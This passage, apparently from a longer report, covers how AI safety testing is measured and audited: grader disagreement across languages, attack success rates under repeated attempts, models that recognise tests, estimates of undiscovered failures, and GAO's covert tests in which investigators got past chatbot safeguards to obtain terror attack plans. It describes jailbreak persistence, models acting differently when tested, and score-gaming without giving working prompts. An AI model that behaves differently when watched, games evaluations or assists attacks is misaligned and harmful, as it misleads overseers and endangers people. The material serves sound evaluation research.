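Language matters as well. Government AI institutes from several countries tested two open models in ten languages and compared a model grader's verdicts with those of human reviewers. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report these rates of disagreement, rounded here to whole percentages:

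| Language | Verdicts on which grader and people differed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 19% |
| Telugu | 15% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 11% |
| Farsi | 9% |
| French | 8% |
| Korean | 7% |
| English, Cantonese, Malay, Kiswahili | 5% or less |

The most common cause was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. In one example, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked about running a DNA test on it. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The grader accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, while the human reviewer thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

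These figures are too rough to rank the languages. Most of the languages had few reviewers, and the Cantonese test left out attempts to override a model's safeguards, the category that caused the most disagreement in the other non-English languages where it was tested. The figures do show that a grader that is reliable in English may not be reliable in other languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) recommends checking a grader separately in each language and having people review at least a small sample in languages with little training data.

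*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested combinations of models and instructions as graders and found the best of them a viable alternative to people for basic quality and security assessments. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that graders' accuracy could fall close to chance on answers produced by adversarial attacks, which can be garbled or oddly phrased, and on answers from models other than the one used to validate the grader. The check against people that Anthropic recommends therefore has to be repeated for each new target and each new kind of attack.

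### The wording of the rule

A grader's instructions can change its verdicts even when the outputs it grades stay the same. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gave graders a strict policy and then a lenient one, and 32% to 71% of the verdicts changed, depending on the grader. Verdicts should change when the policy does, but 6% to 9% also changed when the exceptions were moved to a different place in the policy without changing what it allowed.

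Even the job title in a grader's instructions may affect its verdicts. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) used several sets of instructions with the same meaning, one addressed to a "senior AI safety evaluator" and another to a "seasoned content safety specialist". The measured safety of the same answers varied widely across these sets. The study can't show which wording gave the more accurate verdicts, because it had no correct verdicts to compare them with.

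Suppose the homework helper fails 7% of its tests in March and 5% in April, but someone tidied up the grader's instructions in between. The tidying could account for the entire improvement. The company can find out by regrading March's saved outputs with April's instructions, and it should do the same whenever it replaces the grading model.

### When people disagree

All these comparisons use human verdicts as the standard, but people disagree with one another. *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (The Star, 2025) reports that when OpenAI had clinicians rate ChatGPT's answers to users in distress, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. A model grader can hardly be expected to agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other.

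Companies usually settle disagreements between raters by majority vote. This works well if the minority misread the output or the rule was vague, but badly if the minority knows something the others don't. That may have happened with the stereotypes that Adversarial Nibbler's participants reported and its raters rejected. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of people rating AI-generated images, describes a picture generated from a prompt containing a racial slur. Every Black rater called the picture safe and every other rater called it unsafe, so the result of a majority vote would have depended on the racial makeup of the panel.

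*PluriHarms* (2026) describes a growing body of research that treats disagreement between raters as information about people's values and circumstances. A company still has to decide whether to block the output, and it can't act on every objection. If ten raters each have a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless picture, at least one will object about 40% of the time, but three or more will object only about 1% of the time.

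The homework company could therefore send an output to a second, better-informed panel when three of ten raters object or the objections come mainly from one group. If raters still disagree under a clearer rule, the company should publish how they split and say whose view it followed.

### Comparing attack success rates

Even with a perfect grader, two attack success rates may measure different things, partly because testers count repeated attempts differently. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

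Readers can't simply use this formula to convert one rate into the other, because requests differ in difficulty. Here are three models that all fail on 1% of single attempts:

| How the failures are spread | 1 attempt per request | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request succeeds 1% of the time | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| One request in ten succeeds 10% of the time, the others never | 1% | 7% | 10% |
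| One request in 100 always succeeds, the others never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) handles this by estimating how the chance of success varies across requests. Under its model, repeated attempts reduce the share of requests that have never succeeded much more slowly than the simple formula implies.

Chouldechova and colleagues show how such differences have misled researchers. They reexamined a paper that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for an older attack. The new attack was graded on the most promising of 392 answers to each request, while the older attack was graded on a single answer.

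They also sent 160 undisguised requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that made its answers more random. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, also with about 50 tries. The two experiments used different graders, so the five-point gap is only approximate, but much of that attack's success may have come from repeated tries.

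The choice of requests can also distort a rate. Some of those 160 supposedly harmful requests were innocent, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests on political activities, so a model that sensibly answered the other nine would have looked dangerous.

A grader's errors can also make one model look safer than another when both fail equally often. In an example from the same paper, two systems each fail half the time, and the grader classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. But it catches 90% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless answers, compared with 76% and 16% for the second. The measured failure rate is therefore 60% for the first system and 46% for the second. This can happen in practice when, for example, a model refuses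 in an unusual way that graders misclassify as compliance.

Giving each attack the same number of attempts doesn't guarantee equal effort either. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that some attacks use extra models or heavy computation for each attempt. Testers can avoid many of these problems by saving every attempt and its verdict, so that others can recalculate the rate per attempt, per request or with a different grader. If they keep only the final percentage, they can rarely correct a comparison later.

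### Models that recognize a test

Trusting a test's verdict means assuming that the model behaves in the test as it would in use. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

Suppose the homework helper recognizes 60% of its tests as tests and fails 1% of those, but fails 10% of the time when it doesn't detect a test. Its measured failure rate would be 4.6%, less than half the 10% rate students would encounter.

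There is fairly strong evidence that models can distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that a simple statistical test could separate the two kinds of prompt much better than chance in all six. However, this doesn't prove that the models use the distinction when answering.

Evidence about behavior is more mixed. Some models write in their reasoning that a request looks like a test, and *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that models refused more often when they did so. This is only a correlation, and it could arise because a crudely harmful request both looks like a test and deserves a refusal. Experiments that alter a model's internal representation of being tested provide better evidence. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*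 (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which altering this representation changed how often models complied with harmful requests.

The effect may still be small for many models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues that found a compliance gap of more than 1% in only five of 25 models, and another by Knecht and colleagues in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. Testers also cannot summarize the problem in one number. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models, which found at least three traits that were only weakly related, so a model that spots tests well in one experiment may not do so in another.

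Counting how often a model's output mentions a test is a poor check, because the model may detect a test without mentioning it, or mention it and behave as usual. The homework company would do better to write tests that resemble students' real messages, including typos, and run them through the finished app. After launch, it can compare the results with a human-reviewed sample of similar requests from real students. A higher failure rate among the real requests would be a warning sign, though it could also mean that students ask for things in ways the testers never tried.

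## Can the failures nobody has found be estimated?

A developer can estimate how often undiscovered failures will occur, provided that future requests resemble the ones it has already tested. The developer can't tell from this estimate what those failures are or how much harm they will do.

The simplest method uses only the number of tests that found no failures. Testers who have found failures can also use how often each kind occurred. A newer method measures how close the model came to failing on each request.

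### When every test comes back clean

Suppose the homework company draws n requests at random from students' real messages, runs each through the app once and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of a result this good is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

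The 3 in the rule of three is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up. After 3,000 tests with no failures, a company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. That still allows up to about 1,000 failures in a million similar requests.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible in a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
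| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

If one of the 3,000 tests fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or 1 in 630. If the company then fixes that failure and reruns the same 3,000 requests with no failures, the result is weaker evidence for the original bound of 1 in 1,000 than a clean run on 3,000 new requests would be, because the company has adjusted the model to the old ones.

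The bound is also too low if the tests are near-copies of each other. Suppose testers wrote 30 requests and reworded each one 100 times. If all the rewordings of a request pass or fail together, the 3,000 results count as only 30 independent tests, and the bound is about 10%. Angell and colleagues found that rewording can greatly change the odds of failure, so such a test set is probably worth between 30 and 3,000 independent tests. The bound is even less reliable if the grader misses failures.

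### Kinds seen only once

A list of known failures contains some information about the missing ones. The unseen mass is the chance that the next failure belongs to a kind not yet found. The Good–Turing estimator gives it as

unseen mass ≈ s/n

where n is the number of findings and s is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once. If red teamers have recorded 2,000 successful attacks and 60 kinds appeared only once, the estimate is 60/2,000, or 3%. About three in every 100 further successes would be of a new kind.

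The estimate works by treating each finding as if it had come last. A finding whose kind appears nowhere among the other 1,999 would then have been the first of its kind. This is true of 60 of the 2,000 findings, or 3%. The argument assumes that the findings are independent draws from a source that doesn't change, so that any of them could have come last.

The statistician I. J. Good published the estimator in 1953. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to his work with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. Good gave Turing most of the credit. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple argument for the formula, but Good later forgot the details. Ecologists now use the estimator to calculate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a species they haven't recorded.

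*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the ecologists' methods to fuzzing, which feeds software huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to expose flaws. Böhme treated each input as an animal and each program behavior as a species. He fuzzed six open-source programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved with more testing, though he calls the evaluation preliminary.

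The method can give a bound even when no test has failed, as Böhme explains in *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018). Testers sort the harmless behaviors into kinds too. Any failure would then be a new kind, so the chance of a failure can't exceed the chance of seeing a new kind. For a model that writes free text, this bound is usually loose. If the company sorted its 3,000 harmless answers into kinds and 90 kinds appeared only once, the estimate would be 3%, compared with 0.1% from the 3/n rule.

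### Whether to keep looking

Böhme also gives formulas for predicting what further testing would find. They need one more count, d, the number of kinds that appeared exactly twice. The number of kinds still missing, k, is then roughly

k ≈ s² / (2d)

If 30 kinds appeared twice, k is 60² / 60, or 60. This is best read as a minimum, because a sample can't reveal how many extremely rare kinds exist. After m more findings, the estimated unseen mass would be

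(s/n) × (nk / (nk + s))ᵐ⁺¹

With another 2,000 successful attacks, the unseen mass would fall from 3% to about 1.1%, and testers would find about 38 of the 60 missing kinds. The company can weigh that against the cost of the extra work.

The overlap between two teams' findings gives another estimate of how many kinds of failure exist. If the teams search independently and all kinds are equally easy to find, the total is about the product of the two teams' counts divided by the number they share. If each team found 40 kinds, the estimate would be about 46 with 35 in common, or 320 with only five in common. Some kinds are always easier to find than others, which raises the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

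For a release decision, the combined probability of the undiscovered kinds of failure is more useful than a count of them. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, point out that ten defects in an obscure settings menu put fewer users at risk than one on the sign-in screen.

### From testers to users

Their paper, from July 2026, applies s/n to beta testing, in which ordinary users try software before its full release. The formula is the same as for fuzzing, but the sample reflects how often people encounter each bug rather than how often a fuzzer's input generator does.

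The same distinction applies to red teaming, since the 3% in the example is a share of red teamers' successful attacks. If the homework helper failed on 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests, and students ran into the same mix of failures as the red team, about 3 requests in a million would fail in a new way. The two mixes rarely match, so the company would need findings from students to estimate this rate properly.

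Estimating the undiscovered failures would also require a record of every encounter with a failure. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn against using public bug archives, because most defects there have only one report, however many people ran into them. They recommend automatic records, such as crash logs. Software can log its own crashes, but detecting a harmful picture requires a grader or a complaint, and a student who asked for the picture is unlikely to complain.

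Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call s/n an upper bound on the probability that a user encounters an undiscovered defect, but it is an upper bound only on average. They simulated a product with 20 equally common bugs and drew samples of 25 encounters. The estimate averaged 29.3% and the true probability averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was too low in 47% of samples. With 100 encounters it was too low in 11%, mainly because most samples of that size contained all 20 bugs and left no risk to underestimate.

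They also argue that the bound covers bugs hidden behind other bugs, since a user can reach a hidden bug only by getting past the one in front of it. This works for the current product but can fail after a repair. Suppose a bug crashes the picture editor for 10% of testers, and a second bug would affect the same people if the editor hadn't crashed. Testers report the crash many times, so it adds nothing to s, and the estimate could be zero. Once the company fixes the crash, 10% of users encounter the second bug. The paper describes the estimate as a snapshot that developers should recalculate as they gather more reports. Something similar can happen with a model when a developer blocks one wording and users move on to another.

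### The margin of error

How far the 3% could be from the truth depends on what the company is willing to assume. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, gives a formula for the typical error, apart from very small terms:

typical error ≈ √[(2d/n + (s/n)(1 − s/n)) / n]

Strictly, d and s should be averages over many samples, but a company can approximate them with its own counts. With 2,000 findings, 60 kinds seen once and 30 seen twice, the typical error is about 0.5 percentage points. Doubling it gives a rough range of 2% to 4%. Skorski also calculates the typical error in the worst case over all possible distributions, which is √(0.608/n), or 1.7 points here.

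A firm guarantee is much wider. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses Good–Turing to study models' false statements, gives a result by McAllester and Ortiz. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate is within

1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / n)

of the truth. For 2,000 findings and 95% confidence, this comes to 11.4 percentage points, so the company could guarantee only that the unseen mass is below about 14.4%. To bring the margin down to one point, it would need roughly 257,000 successful attacks. The range of 2% to 4% is a more realistic picture of the sampling error, but it doesn't come with the same guarantee.

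The estimate also depends on what the testers count as a kind, which neither margin covers. If they treated every wording as its own kind, each of the 2,000 findings could be the only one of its kind, and the estimated unseen mass would be 100%. If they filed everything under "sexual content", the estimate would be zero. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) groups text by form instead of meaning, so paraphrases count as separate kinds. This inflates the number of kinds seen once, so the paper treats its estimates as upper bounds. The homework company should settle its definitions before it starts counting, and could report the estimate under both a coarse and a fine set of kinds.

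### Extrapolating from near misses

A clean result looks the same whether the model came close to failing or not. Jones and colleagues make use of the difference. They measure the elicitation probability, p, of each request in a test set and convert it to a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural, and the score rises with the probability. A probability of one in a million scores −2.63, 1% scores −1.53 and 50% scores 0.37.

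Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate floods larger than any on record, suggests a pattern among the highest scores. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of requests that score above a value Q is roughly a straight line:

log(share above Q) = aQ + b

The slope, a, is negative because fewer requests exceed a higher score. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and then extend it. To forecast the highest score among n requests, they look for the score that one request in n exceeds:

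log(1/n) = aQ + b

Q = −(log n + b) / a

The last step in their paper mistakenly has a minus sign in front of b. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct version. A final formula, p = e^(−e^(−Q)), turns the score back into a probability.

Here is an example with just two points on the line. The company tests 1,000 requests and finds that one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. The line through these points has a = −5.68 and b = −15.58:

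| Number of requests | Elicitation probability that one of them should reach | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 26% | Forecast |

No request in the test set produced harmful output more than about once in 100 tries, but the forecast is that one request in 100,000 would produce it about once in eight tries. With the misprinted sign, that forecast would be 99%. Jones and colleagues could hardly have made accurate forecasts with that sign, so the error is probably only in the printed formula.

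### How accurate the forecasts are

To test the method, Jones and colleagues used a model to write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They ran the requests mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, two Anthropic models from 2024, and on versions of those models from before safety training. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were.

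The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. This is an advantage for safety because underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. But with a tenfold error, a forecast of 1 in 1,000 could mean a true rate of 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The longest forecasts also covered only about a thousand times as many requests as the test set, far short of the gap between most test sets and billions of real requests.

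Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate from the model's internal probabilities. A model can word the same information in many other ways, so this measure understates the chance of a harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated harmful content. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

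Later researchers have found more efficient ways to measure small elicitation probabilities. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, in which they alter the model's internal activity so that the model gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. They could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

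*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged. As the model writes a batch of answers, the method repeatedly shifts effort toward the unfinished answers that seem most likely to turn harmful, and keeps track of the probabilities.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* estimates the probability of rare behaviors using only a model's replies. It multiplies the fractions of prompts that reach successive levels of severity. If 10% of prompts reach the first level, 10% of those reach the second, and 10% of those reach the third, the probability of reaching the third level is 1 in 1,000. The prompts come from an artificial distribution, however, and the paper says its probabilities don't estimate how often a behavior occurs in real use.

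Better measurements don't guarantee a better forecast. Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30% of a set of 7,725 requests to forecast the worst results among the other 70%, and the forecast was accurate. But the whole set consisted of rewordings of 309 requests, split at random, so nearly every request in the second group had the same original as some request in the first. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method can forecast results for new wordings of known requests, but only weak evidence that it can do so for requests based on new ideas.

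Schwarzer and Niekum tried Jones and colleagues' method on real prompts that WildChat had marked as toxic. They scored each prompt by the chance that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast for 2,050 prompts based on 250 was about 60 times too low.

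The forecast can fail because the line bends beyond the test set, or because the test set lacks a rare and more dangerous kind of request. Schwarzer and Niekum illustrated the second problem with a game in which a model had to keep a password secret. Specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, compared with about 6% for a later set of 891. A line fitted to the scores of ordinary prompts could not predict how the model would respond to the optimized ones.

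This may explain why Jones and colleagues did better. All their requests about a given substance came from the same instructions to the same model, so they were probably much more alike than real users' prompts. The two studies also differed in their models and scores, so this explanation is uncertain.

Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model so that its worst results are easier to forecast. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. But the training has to include the rare kinds of request, so it can't improve forecasts for a kind that nobody has thought of. They also warn that a model trained to improve a score may learn to do that without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply.

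### When future requests differ from the sample

All these estimates assume that future inputs will resemble the tested ones. Red-team results usually violate this assumption because red teamers look for inputs that cause failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes finding a failure from estimating its probability.

Attackers also adapt, but Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who did not adjust their requests to the model's replies. Suppose one message in ten million would make the homework helper produce a sexual picture of a classmate. Random testing would almost certainly miss it, but a determined student could start with a mild request, see what the helper accepts, and get the picture in 50 tries. The 3/n bound doesn't limit that student's chance of success because each attempt depends on the last. Böhme says his estimate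 covers an attacker whose tools and resources are no better than the tester's.

Users copy requests that work, so a bound on the failure rate can quickly become outdated. Random testing with 3,000 messages would miss a request that always succeeds but makes up one in a million messages 99.7% of the time. If its inventor then posts it in a group chat and it grows to one in 100 messages, as copied requests multiplied on X, it will cause 10,000 failures per million messages, ten times the bound the company correctly calculated for the previous week's messages.

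Past traffic also contains no attempts to misuse a feature that doesn't exist yet, and no formula can correct for that. Similarly, Böhme points out that if a fuzzer for phone apps can't simulate a low battery, its estimates leave out every bug that only a low battery triggers.

When testers repeat one another, the Good–Turing estimate can be far too low. If 1,000 of the 2,000 successful attacks were copies of one person's template, removing the copies would leave the 60 kinds seen once but halve the number of successful attacks, so the estimate would double to 6%. Teams that share a public dataset can also push the estimate toward zero, because few kinds will appear only once.

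A sample can mislead even when it looks typical. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two streams of requests can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their most extreme results. They also tested a larger difference in the password game, where the squared forecast error rose from about 3 to 14 when the test set contained only the mildest family of attacks and the later set contained the others.

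A company can check the assumption by comparing predictions with what later testing finds, as Böhme suggests. In the running example, the next 500 successful attacks should include about 13 new kinds. If testers find 50, the attacks have probably changed and the company should discard the old estimate. An accurate prediction is encouraging, but the next product update or viral post can still make the estimate useless.

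### Rare failures can be mild or grave

The estimate of the unseen mass depends on how often each kind of failure appears, not on how severe it is. It would be 3% whether each of the 60 kinds seen once were a mild insult or advice that could kill a student. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge the same limit in their bound for software, which counts a crash on the sign-in screen the same as a cosmetic glitch.

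The known failures are also a poor guide to how severe the undiscovered ones will be. People may be more reluctant to try to elicit the gravest harms, and a model's developer has probably trained it hardest against them. Both would make a sample of failures less likely to include the gravest ones.

The homework company could estimate grave failures separately. Suppose that 40 of its 2,000 successful attacks led to grave harm, and that ten kinds appeared only once among those 40. The chance that the next grave failure will be of a new kind is then about 25%, far above the overall 3%. But the company will often have the least data about the failures that matter most, and with only 40 findings, the typical error could be as much as 12 percentage points.

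### Can testing prove that no failures remain?

No finite number of random tests can show that a model never fails. If one model never fails and another fails on one request in ten million, there is a 99.97% chance that neither will fail in 3,000 tests, in which case the results can't distinguish them. More tests would help with this pair, but another model's failures could always be rarer still. Böhme cites an argument by Hamlet and Taylor that, however long a fuzzer runs without finding a flaw, testers can't claim with any degree of confidence that none exists. They can only put a limit on how often one would appear.

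Very small risks are similarly hard to estimate. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas cite a proof by Mossel and Ohannessian that nobody can reliably estimate the unseen mass without assumptions about how common the rare kinds are. This is compatible with the guarantee from McAllester and Ortiz, which needs no such assumptions, because the guarantee limits the error in percentage points, while the proof concerns the error relative to the true value. If the true unseen mass is 0.1% and the estimate is 0.001%, the error is less than a tenth of a percentage point, yet the estimate is 100 times too low. Someone relying on it would expect 10 failures of unseen kinds in a million, when the true figure is about 1,000.

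Some engineers have doubted whether anyone can extrapolate from software tests. Böhme describes a comparison that the computer scientist John Rushby made in 1992. An engineer can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behavior changes smoothly between them. Software can work on one input and fail on a nearly identical one, so a passed test shows little about similar inputs. Böhme replies that statistical estimates rely on random sampling rather than smooth behavior, much as an opinion poll can work even when neighbors vote differently.

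Böhme also accepts that anyone can write a program with a flaw too rare for these methods to detect, but says typical programs aren't like that. This answer is reasonable for accidental errors that ordinary users run into, but less reassuring when people are deliberately looking for the rare input, because they only need to find it once to share it.

Programmers can sometimes prove that software has no flaws of a certain type by checking its code mathematically instead of running tests. Such a proof needs an exact definition of the flaw. The homework company might prove that its app never sends a student's picture to anyone outside the class, since that rule concerns accounts and permissions. It has no exact definition of a humiliating picture, and the people who judge its outputs don't always agree on one.

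## Who checks a developer's claim of coverage, and on what evidence?

Developers mostly check their own claims of coverage. They choose the tests, run them and decide which results to publish. Outsiders can check a claim by attacking the finished product, auditing the developer's records, or investigating after something has gone wrong.

### The US government's covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) carries out investigations for Congress. In spring 2026 its staff posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to get help planning terrorist attacks. GAO released the results on November 18 in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). The investigators got information an attacker could use from all four platforms, in less than 12 hours on each.

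MeriTalk (2026), a news site about government technology, reports that GAO picked the platforms using survey and web traffic data, then randomly assigned two to a mass-casualty bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid. The tests triggered safeguards on every platform, such as refusals, deleted information and suspended accounts, but the investigators got past them each time. They checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and judged them largely viable. The plans also contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps and an attack date that didn't match a scheduled event (IBTimes UK, *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, 2026).

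GAO agreed with Anthropic that GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results didn't support comparisons among platforms. GAO tested each platform once. Even a platform that fails only 5% of such tests could fail the one it was given, so a single failure is very weak evidence of a platform's failure rate.

The tests do prove that each platform failed at least once that spring. One verified example refutes a claim that a product never helps with such attacks, however many tests the product has passed. But GAO had already written in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (December 2025) that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse. If every product fails when a tester is determined enough, a failure doesn't show whether the developer tested carefully or hardly at all.

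A pass would also have been hard to interpret. If one platform had passed after 12 hours of testing, it might have been safer than the others, or it might have been given the scenario it handled better. The investigators might also have succeeded with another hour.

Larger tests can better measure how often chatbots assist with harmful requests. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which also counted Grok's images, tested chatbots with CNN in late 2025 on scenarios such as school shootings and political assassinations. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the chatbots gave "actionable assistance" in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%. Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses, yet GAO's investigators got usable information from it a few months later. The scenarios and probably the versions differed,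 but a chatbot can do far better than its rivals on average and still fail against a persistent tester. Neither test measured how often real users make such requests.

### Three bad answers or one successful attack

OpenAI reviewed 325 of the responses from GAO's test of ChatGPT and judged that three fell short of its policies, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The failure rate is 0.9% if counted by response but 100% if counted by test, because GAO ran one test on ChatGPT and obtained what it wanted.

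Both figures can be correct. The rate per response helps show how reliably the model follows OpenAI's rules, while the rate per test helps show whether a determined person eventually gets a plan. The lower figure also depends on OpenAI's own grading. An answer that breaks no rule by itself, such as a description of a public place, can become part of an attack plan.

OpenAI objected that GAO hadn't consistently separated what ChatGPT contributed from what the investigators already knew or found elsewhere. The objection is reasonable, since the investigators did draw on outside sources and their own experience when they assembled the plans. An auditor with the full transcripts could settle the question by recording where each important detail first appeared.

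The company then sent the same requests to a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which refused the ones that had produced the three bad answers. Nobody outside OpenAI has verified this. Even if it is right, replaying old requests is only a regression test, and it doesn't show what would happen if a tester tried something else after a refusal.

Anthropic raised a different objection, that GAO had no baseline without AI and so couldn't measure uplift, which is how much a tool adds to what someone could do anyway. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new but claims that the platforms turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. That comparison is an estimate. GAO agreed in its reply that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work. To measure it, GAO could have given the same task to similar teams,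 some with only a search engine. If the search-only teams had needed 14 hours, the finding would be much less alarming than if they had needed a month.

SpaceXAI, the company now responsible for Grok, pointed out that GAO had used paid accounts based in the United States. The company considers these less risky than free or foreign accounts and moderates them differently. GAO's result may therefore not apply to other Grok users, and a coverage map for a platform that moderates this way needs an axis for account type.

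Some safeguards took effect only after the investigators had the information. IBTimes UK reports that one company suspended an investigator's account after the testing ended, and that two others removed parts of the chat histories. GAO couldn't tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors. A late suspension may prevent a second attempt, but the user already has the answer. Because the platform controls the original chat history, outside testers should save their own copy of every exchange.

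### Secrecy and speed

GAO withheld its prompts, its methods and which platform produced which plan, because the details could help others repeat the tests. *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (Cybernews, 2026) quotes Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, as describing a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to publish at all.

This secrecy also makes the findings hard to check. Anthropic told GAO it couldn't verify them, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, the company thanked GAO for its care with sensitive material and asked for any further detail it could use to reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards.

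Developers have the same reason to keep their own test prompts private. Users of X copied each other's requests to Grok within days, and they would copy a published list of working prompts just as readily. But a developer can show an auditor everything and publish only the counts. If the homework company reported that its picture editor failed four of 600 tests in Spanish, a student would learn almost nothing about how to make it fail.

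Outside testing is also slow. GAO's audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026 and produced four tests. By the time it came out, all four developers said they had improved their products. An auditor with standing access could repeat a test after each major update, though the developer or a government would have to pay for it.

### What an auditor would need to see

A covert tester sees the product but not the developer's tests. To judge a claim of coverage, an auditor needs the records behind it. For the homework helper, they would include the following:

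| Evidence | What the auditor would look for |
|---|---|
| Threat model, a description of who might cause harm, why and by what means | Ordinary students with a classmate's photo, as well as skilled attackers |
| Harm taxonomy | Harms that the company derived from its own features, users and past incidents |
| Coverage map | The number of tests in every cell, with separate marks for untested and impossible cells |
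| Sampling method | How testers chose the inputs, and how many were rewordings of one another |
| Grader validation | Human checks of the grader in each language and on each new version of the app |
| Exclusions | Every test that the company skipped, and whether the reason was law, safety or money |
| Changes since testing | Later updates to the model, its instructions, its filters and the app's features |

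A serious problem in any row can undermine the whole claim. If the company ran all 288,000 tests on its map and then let students share pictures outside their class, it would have no results for the new audience.

The auditor should check the map too. Suppose testers mislabeled 5% of the cells, perhaps by counting English prompts as Spanish ones. An auditor who picked 50 cells at random and read the tests in them would have a 92% chance of finding at least one mislabeled cell. The auditor should also write new inputs for those cells, because the company may have fixed the app's response to the old ones.

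System cards contain only part of this evidence. A reader can't reconstruct a coverage map from xAI's card for Grok 4.1. The card also gives no results for the filter on child sexual abuse material, and an auditor would have asked why. OpenAI's study of replayed ChatGPT conversations is stronger on sampling, but an auditor would still have to ask about new features.

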